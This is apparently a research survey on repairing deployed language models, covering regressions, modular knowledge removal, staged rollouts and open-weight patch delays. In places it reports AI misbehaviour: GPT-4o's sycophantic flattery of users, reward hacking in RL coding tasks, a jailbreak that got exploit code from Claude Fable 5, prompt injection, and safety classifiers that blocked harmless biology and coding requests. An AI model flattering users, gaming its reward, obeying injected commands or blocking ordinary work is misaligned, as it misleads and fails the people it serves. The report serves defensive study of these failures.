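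Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on what the user needs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions when the scoring was strict about format, but only 0.04 points lower when it was lenient. A person reading the answers might not care, while a program that expects an exact format could stop working. The size of a regression can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), researchers used models to judge whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got 28 percent of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had made correctly wrong, and with another prompt it got 11.5 percent wrong.

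### Keeping the old answers

Regressions are hard to avoid because even small changes to training can cause them. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found significant regressions in older language models after changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. One update to a larger model produced about eight times as many negative flips (answers that went from right to wrong) as one would expect from the gain in accuracy.

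Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one's answers, a technique called distillation. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version that trains the model to keep its flip rate within a set limit. *MUSCLE* (2024) instead trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to make the new model's answers more compatible with the old one's. According to Cacioli, this cut negative flips by up to 40 percent. *FlipGuard* (2024) applies a similar constraint while a model learns from people's preferences.

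An approach that takes less compute is to blend the old and new weights, for example by adding 30 percent of each old weight to 70 percent of the corresponding new one. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work from 2024 that proposed this as a way to reduce negative flips while keeping an update's gains. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that blending did not reduce forgetting in its experiments, possibly because the weights had moved too far apart. *Beyond Learning* (2026) explores transplanting some of a model's inner layers to restore a lost ability, which also requires no retraining.

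A provider could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of requests. In one update, sending the old model the requests on which the new one was least confident recovered 40 percent of the correct answers lost on school maths problems. But the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Of the three cases they examined in detail, only one showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points on a small programming test, and it used a different signal to choose the requests.

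All these methods are meant to preserve the old model's behaviour, which is awkward when the update is meant to remove a flaw. A developer who trains a repaired model to imitate the old one has to leave out the harmful answers, or the flaw may return. Sending requests back to the old model is riskier still, because an attacker who can get a jailbreak sent there will be attacking an unpatched model.

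## Can models be built in parts that can be removed or repaired separately?

Entanglement is one reason regressions are hard to avoid. Programmers limit this problem in ordinary software by dividing a program into parts and recording every change, so that they can inspect it, combine it with someone else's or undo it. Researchers have tried to do both with language models, and recording changes is easier than dividing a model into parts.

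### Version control for weights

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, proposed building models like open-source software, with many contributors improving one shared product through small changes. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), a paper Raffel co-wrote, presented a tool for this that extends Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. At the time, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 10,000 variants of BERT, an older language model, and there was no routine way to combine the work that had gone into them.

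Earlier tools treated a model's weights as one file, so changing a single weight meant storing and sending everything again. Git-Theta splits the file into grids of weights and saves only the grids that changed. It can also save a compact description of a change. For example, a rank-one edit like ROME's to a grid of 4,096 by 16,384 weights takes only 20,480 numbers to describe, instead of 67 million. If two contributors change the same grid, Git-Theta can merge their versions, for instance by averaging.

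This makes updates smaller and lets anyone who kept the history go back to an earlier version, but it doesn't make updates easier to understand. A programmer can often work out what a changed line of code does, but can tell little from a list of changed grids about how the model will now behave. Merging updates is also risky. When Arif and colleagues averaged their toxicity patch with their bias patch, the toxicity patch stopped working.

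### A module for each risky subject

A developer can remove one ability and leave the others alone only if the model stores that ability separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which sets up separate places for abilities before training starts. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

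The developer first decides which subjects might need removing and labels the training text about each one. GRAM then adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer's MLP for each subject. All the groups for one subject make up a module, and the rest of the model is the core. In the main experiment, on a model with about 800 million weights, each MLP had 6,400 ordinary neurons and another 640 per subject. One module contained about 49 million weights.

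When the model trains on a text about viruses, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token, but training updates the module every time and the core only half the time. (Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version in which the core is frozen for such text.) On general text, training always updates the core, and one time in five it also includes a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

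After training, each layer's MLP computes

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + … + m₄ · module₄(h),

where h stands for the activations coming in, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Deleting a module has the same effect as fixing its m at 0. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

### What deleting a module removes

The researchers compared each model with a baseline of the same size trained on all the data. A score of 0.5 on a subject means the model predicts text about that subject as well as the baseline did halfway through training, and a score of 1 means it matches the finished baseline.

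The first experiment used a tiny model trained on children's stories. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel woke before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when its module for alien stories was on, but had Samuel see tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

The researchers trained the 800-million-weight model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a separate model from scratch for each combination of subjects, leaving out the unwanted text. The LoRA version starts with a filtered model and trains a small add-on for each subject. MaxEnt, an unlearning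 method, trains a finished model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on the unwanted subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

The table gives average scores from Roland and colleagues for five versions of each model, one with no special subjects and four with one subject each.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after hostile fine-tuning |
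|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt had the lowest score on removed subjects before the attack, but the attack restored most of what it had suppressed. GRAM nearly matched filtering with one training run instead of five. But the LoRA version took just as little compute to train and resisted the attack slightly better.

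These averages hide large differences between subjects. When the researchers left only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Even with its cybersecurity module off, the model predicted security papers as well as the baseline had three-quarters of the way through training. The modules probably didn't cause this, because the LoRA version scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, and its base model had never trained on the security papers. A model seems to learn most of what it needs to predict those papers from ordinary code and scientific papers. The score counts every word, including routine ones, so it doesn't directly measure skill at hacking. Still, it suggests that some subjects overlap too much with general knowledge for any arrangement of neurons to separate them.

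GRAM did better than LoRA in two other tests. With all four modules on, GRAM's score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while the LoRA version's score fell from 0.95 to 0.76 with all four add-ons on. The second test, on a smaller model, removed half the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so they learned the unwanted subjects anyway and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM scored 0.60, although hostile fine-tuning raised this to 0.76.

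This is probably because a module that already specialises in a subject absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, whether or not that text is labelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on a forerunner of GRAM, reports a similar advantage over filtering for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with some wrong labels. But in practice a labelling system may keep missing the same kind of document, which is harder to handle than labels missing at random.

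The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept only virology. GRAM's score on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and its score after hostile fine-tuning fell from 1.09 to 0.45. The attack worked completely on the smallest model and hardly at all on the largest. This looks encouraging, but the attacker had half a million tokens at every size while the training data grew about a hundredfold, and the two largest sizes had only one run each.

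All of these scores are relative to a baseline of the same size, but absolute ability is what matters to someone worried about misuse. A 5-billion-weight model 42 percent of the way through training contains far more knowledge than a fully trained 50-million-weight model, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured only how well the models predict text, not whether a model can still carry out a dangerous task. The researchers have not yet worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, which means training it to follow requests as a chatbot does. That training might weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

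### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering against much heavier attacks. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model listed warning terms, and a program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. The strictest version removed every such document, about 8 percent of the pre-training data. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

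The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did no worse than an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so web search could make up for some of what a model never learned. A kind of fine-tuning called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on forbidden subjects, largely prevented the models from using the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A model with a deleted module would presumably have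 the same weakness.

### Parts trained by different people

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The name is misleading, because the experts don't divide neatly by subject, and developers normally train them all together.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained the experts separately so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each contributor takes the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private data. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work reasonably well together. The router has a row of numbers for each expert, and scores the expert by multiplying that row by the activations and adding up the results. Developers can therefore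 add or remove an expert and its row without further training. The researchers tested this with seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the combined model did 41 percent better on average than the public model alone.

Removing an expert from FlexOlmo removes all influence of its data, because no other part of the model trained on that data. Removal in GRAM may leave some influence behind, because the core learns from half of the labelled text. FlexOlmo's design could also help with backdoors. If one contributor had poisoned their data and the others suspected the right contributor, they could remove that expert without finding the secret signal. They could also replace a faulty expert with a retrained one, which is about as close as language models come to swapping a broken part. They would still need to retest the whole model, because the router might send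 text to different experts.

The guarantee covers data, but a developer usually wants to remove an ability. If the public model learned the same thing from the open web, removing the expert leaves that knowledge in place.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM, filtering and FlexOlmo all require a decision before the model learns the subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the knowledge afterwards with REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained.

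The researchers added eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text activated much more often than general text did, and weakened the originals. In the next round of training, hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones. Extra penalties trained the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The researchers then deleted the new experts and lightly applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations in a random direction, to the remaining model.

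Deleting the experts and applying RMU together lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2 percent to 32.4 percent, where guessing would give 25. Deletion alone accounted for less than half of this drop, lowering the score to 62.9 percent. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the rest of the model, and RMU may only have suppressed it.

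REX held up better than RMU alone under 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction tuning. Its score rose only to 42.8 percent, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. But Jin and colleagues got the 42.8 percent by putting the hazardous experts back during the tuning, so that those experts absorbed the relevant changes, and then deleting them again. Someone who downloads an open-weight model stripped of those experts doesn't have them to put back. When the researchers tuned the stripped model directly, its score rose to 63 percent, even though they had removed the life-science material from the tuning data.

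The method also lowered performance in neighbouring subjects. The stripped version of Intern-S2, another of the models tested, scored 68.2 percent on the biology and health questions in MMLU, while a version treated with RMU alone scored 85.8 percent.

### Flaws that nobody foresaw

All these methods need someone to name the unwanted subject and collect examples of it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the examples may not have to cover every form of the problem. The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training by cheating. They had Qwen3-8B write code to solve number puzzles, along with a test of its own answer. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by dropping one of the puzzle's rules, or by solving an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor could detect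 only the first trick.

When the researchers penalised the attempts that the monitor caught, the model gave up that trick and instead dropped a rule in about 26 percent of its attempts. Their method, GRAFT, left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts change only a removable set of neurons. After they deleted those neurons, the model hardly cheated in any way. It may never have had a reason to discover the other tricks. But in simpler tests with a much smaller model, GRAFT also suppressed kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. The researchers still had to know to look for cheating, and they had to do so while the model trained.

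Deleting a module can protect against jailbreaks that nobody foresaw, but only if developers gave the subject its own module in advance. For example, a model without its virology module can reveal little about virology, however cleverly a new jailbreak is worded. A provider that serves the model through an API could even switch the module off for most users on the day the jailbreak appears, and switch it back on once a classifier can catch it.

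Modules help much less against prompt injection. GRAFT works by separating a bad habit from the useful skills learned at the same time, but the habit of obeying injected commands is largely the same thing as the skill of following instructions. A developer could delete the modules for some dangerous subjects, but a model needs no special knowledge to obey an injected command to forward someone's emails.

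With open weights, timing matters most. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the risky modules before releasing a model. The developer would have to leave them out of the file, since anyone who downloads a model can turn a disabled module back on. The developer would also have to keep the deleted modules secure. When Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back into their stripped Qwen model, its score on the biology test rose from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, so a leak of those experts alone could undo the removal for everyone who had the public version. If the developer has already released the full model, a stripped version helps only the people who choose to switch to it.

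## How does a fix reach the users of an API-served model?

A provider that serves a model through an API can send every user's next request to the repaired version without persuading anyone to switch. But some fixes take weeks to reach everyone, and some customers deliberately stay on an old version for months.

### What a provider can change

Changing the weights is the slowest kind of fix, because the provider has to train and test new ones. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and users didn't have to install anything. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

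A system prompt is only text, so the provider can rewrite it within hours. The provider can also retrain its safety classifiers or change a default setting, such as how long the model reasons before answering.

Providers can also check who their customers are and decide what each can access. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two access levels for approved security defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5.

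Running the servers also lets a provider watch for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy hurts its relations with customers.

### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Providers rarely move all their users to a new model at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released ChatGPT updates at that time. OpenAI ran the new model on sets of test questions and had experts chat with it to check for anything that felt wrong. Safety tests could block the launch. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and checked their ratings and usage before moving everyone else over.

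Live traffic can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in testing, provided someone recognises the faulty answers. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and sends 1 percent of them to the new version, a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests will occur about ten times a day.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing bug that, starting on August 5, sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent two days later. Two other bugs had appeared by then. Anthropic normally tries changes on small "canary" groups first, but its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms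 on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

All three bugs were in the software around the model, and a repair exposed one of them. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. In August 2025, it rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then sometimes produced completely wrong results.

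The usual remedy is a rollback to the previous version. This is quick only if the provider knows which change to reverse and where it caused problems. Anthropic rolled back the rewritten code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, but didn't do so for Claude Opus 3 until September 12, after noticing users' reports.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back GPT-4o's weights after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

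The problem came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

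A small shift in the weights of these signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 1. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and user approval for 20 percent, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.76. If the weights are 60 and 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74.

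OpenAI's tests before launch did not measure sycophancy. The results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their reaction was weak evidence, because the model had been trained partly to win users' approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user response and launched it.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the faulty version was gone within about five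 days of its release.

A rollback fixes only the problems an update introduced, and it also discards the update's improvements. It can't fix a jailbreak that also works on the previous version. After rolling back a sycophantic update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

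After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls on June 12. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own employees and US residents. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Account controls work well for a short list of approved partners, but not for the whole public at a few hours' notice.

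Anthropic complied but objected. In its June 12 statement, it argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It later tested other models on the tasks from the Amazon report. Many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep these abilities from attackers.

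The government described a more serious problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official also accused Anthropic of responding recklessly to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details at first and had never refused to fix anything. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the order gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes.

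In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the order in Congress. He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and said no such review was required.

The two sides disagree about whether the bypass unlocked exceptional hacking skill or only routine work. Anthropic named models that could do the same tasks, while the officials gave no comparable detail, but Anthropic was judging its own product. It had some outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives, who signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own centre for testing AI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

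### The repair of Fable 5

The fix Anthropic describes was a new safety classifier, trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but this figure doesn't cover attackers who adapt their technique. The weights can presumably still produce the same answers, since Mythos 5 runs on the same model with fewer safeguards.

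The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Even before the suspension, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This left a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the classifiers would still reach only harmless material. Anthropic says this is what happened with the Amazon technique. Widening the margin makes attacks harder but also blocks more requests from honest users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints after the relaunch about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding.

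Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, for a limited set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, nearly three weeks after the suspension. Sangfor can retrain and test its much smaller classifier in less than a day, so testing and negotiation probably caused much of the delay. The letter that ended the controls listed commitments by Anthropic, such as reporting malicious activity to the government. The department also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

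Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to decide how urgent a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

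A technique that only reproduces what weaker models can already do would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary defences for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Customers who stay on old versions

A chatbot's users usually get the provider's default model, but developers who build on an API can often pin their application to a specific version. For example, the name "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to the GPT-4o weights of that date, and OpenAI plans to keep this version available until January 14, 2027. An application pinned to it would not have received the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it would also have missed every later improvement to the weights.

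Pinning a model version freezes its weights but not everything around them. The bugs of August 2025, for example, affected customers who had kept the same version of Sonnet 4 throughout. A provider can also put a new classifier in front of an old model without customers having to change anything, which is another reason to prefer a classifier when a flaw is urgent.

Eventually the provider retires the old version. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or legal requirements call for a faster retirement. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail with an error, so an application that still names that model stops working until someone edits it. Make, an automation service, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15,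 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

Developers have reasons to put off moving to a newer model. They have usually adjusted their prompts to the old model's behavior, and the new one will probably get some questions wrong that the old one got right. Even Anthropic spends time before each release adjusting Claude Code, its programming assistant, to the new model. A new version of the API can also drop features. In the version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, and a program that still sends it gets an error.

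When OpenAI retires a model, customers who fine-tuned it also lose their fine-tuned versions. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service will not be able to start new training jobs there, so they won't be able to use it to fine-tune the replacement.

Cloud resellers add another delay. Many companies use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, and some of these services set their own retirement dates for models. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the 2025 routing bug on September 4. The rollout was complete on Anthropic's and Google's platforms by September 16, and on Amazon's by September 18. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait beyond July 1 to regain access.

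### The costs of central control

A provider that can fix a model for all its users can also change it without telling them. OpenAI did not announce the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when a request concerned building highly capable AI, Anthropic's system made the model less effective without notifying the user, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the activations.

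Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time (quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison, 2026). A hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model or the safeguard had caused it. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and users see when this happens.

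Customers can also lose a model they depend on. During the Fable 5 suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might call the model and warned that a substitute might need its own review. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had not previously treated remote access to software as an export, so other online AI services could face similar orders.

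Ordinary retirements cause smaller losses. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments on a retired model, which Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback. Some users also lose a model they have become attached to. VentureBeat describes a campaign to save GPT-4o, which one critic took as further evidence that the model was too good at pleasing people.

The most obvious danger of a central change is that one mistake reaches every user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three such changes. One was a line added to the system prompt on April 16, which told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. When users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance,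 and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

Anthropic now plans to release such changes more gradually and watch them for longer. This limits the damage a bad update can do but also delays good ones. A provider fixing an awkward tone can wait a week, while one fixing a jailbreak that criminals are already using may have to accept a cruder test and more false alarms.

### Fast delivery of an imprecise fix

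On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in another attempt to reduce flattery. The update was also meant to shorten answers, and Infobae reports that the average answer on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health questions, became about 12 percent shorter. But the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder version of the test. The updated model also made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the model OpenAI had offered in August.

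OpenAI could put this update on its servers without asking free users to install anything, so they received its extra errors along with its more polite responses. Central delivery solves the problem of distribution, but it doesn't make a precise fix easier to find.

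## How does a fix reach the users of an open-weight model?

OpenAI can update ChatGPT on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights and hope that people install them. The user-update problem is the gap between when a developer releases a fix and when the people running the affected copies install it. Ordinary software has the same problem, even though its fixes are usually small and come with clear instructions.

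### How long ordinary patches take

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. Organisations have more reason to fix these than any others. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the more than 13,000 organisations in the latest annual study by Verizon, a telecoms company, fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably leaves out flaws that weren't fully fixed, in which case the typical delay is longer.

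Part of the trouble is the number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 flaws from the catalogue to fix, up from 11 in 2024. Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records collected over four years of these studies. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a post on the Qualys blog, Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Some machines have no fix to install, like the Windows XP computers that WannaCry hit in 2017.

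A security team patching ordinary software can look up the flaw's number, scan its machines for the affected versions, install a fairly small file and check that everything still runs. Someone who runs an open-weight model has to follow the same steps with less information and a much larger file.

### From a new release to a running model

The first difficulty is finding out that a fix exists. In October 2026 Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises the advice, which is to watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported vulnerabilities. With an API-served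 model, the provider does most of this monitoring.

The next step is to identify the version in use, which can be hard. For example, Moonshot AI distributes its open-weight model Kimi K3 through Hugging Face, where the model's page provides commands for loading it. These commands specify the repository, "moonshotai/Kimi-K3", but no version, so they fetch whatever files are there at the time. If Moonshot AI replaces a file, two people who run the same command a month apart can end up with different models under the same name.

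Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, so a user can request a specific revision and record which one they used. This record makes it easy to check later whether a warning applies. However, the model won't change until the user requests a different revision.

Some programs check for changed files whenever they load a model, so they get a fix automatically if the developer overwrites the old files. But developers usually publish a new version under a new name, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro in October 2026. A program set to load K3 will keep loading K3. Updating the program that runs the model doesn't fix the model either. Installing the repaired version of Ollama, for example, closed the leak in its memory but left the model's weights unchanged.

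Users also have to download the new version, which can be very large. A copy of Moonshot AI's K3 in another user's Hugging Face account consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or roughly 1.6 terabytes. A connection that downloads a 13-gigabyte model in 19 minutes would need about a day and a half for this one. The user also needs disk space for both versions, at least until the new one is known to work. A prefix patch of a few megabytes would avoid nearly all of this downloading and storage, if the developer could make one that fixed the flaw.

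A company may take longer to test an updated model than to download it. The Entrepreneur opinion piece *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents fixed weights as an advantage for businesses. A company may have tested a model on hundreds of its own cases, and an update that changes the tone or structure of the answers can force it to repeat those tests. With open weights, the company decides when to switch to the update and repeat them.

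This is a benefit because new versions often fail on questions that earlier versions answered correctly. The same risk gives users a good reason to put off a security fix, particularly when it comes in a release that changes many other things. A provider eventually retires old versions of an API-served model, but downloaded weights keep working for as long as someone has a machine that can run them.

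Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them and never handle the weights. They get updates much as users of any other API do. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available in its apps and API on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, so its customers could switch up to 12 days before anyone could install the model elsewhere.

### Compressed and merged copies

Many people run a derivative model instead of an exact copy of the developer's weights. A derivative is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy of a released model. Publishing a repaired version does not change existing derivatives, and the developer may not know that they exist.

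Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Suppose a compressed copy keeps only multiples of 0.1, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. The developer then repairs the original by lowering this weight to 0.34. Someone who applies the same change, −0.03, to the compressed copy gets 0.37, which rounds back to 0.4, so the repair is lost.

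Compressing the repaired weights from scratch works in this case, because 0.34 rounds to 0.3. But a weight that the developer lowered from 0.32 to 0.29 rounds to 0.3 before and after the repair, so even a properly made copy can lose part of a small repair. Real methods use finer steps, and rounding errors partly cancel across billions of weights, so only a test of the compressed copy can show how much of the repair is left.

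Merging two models by averaging their weights dilutes a repair made to only one of them. If the repair lowers a weight in that model by 0.4, the same weight in a new merge falls by only 0.2. Half a repair may have very little effect, as Arif and colleagues found when they averaged two of their patches.

People also make derivatives of derivatives. One person may fine-tune a model for medical questions, a second may compress the result for laptops, and a third may install it. The repair reaches the laptop only after all three have acted in turn. If each took 43 days, the median for the flaws in Verizon's study, the repair would take more than four months to arrive. If the person who fine-tuned the model had lost interest, it would never arrive.

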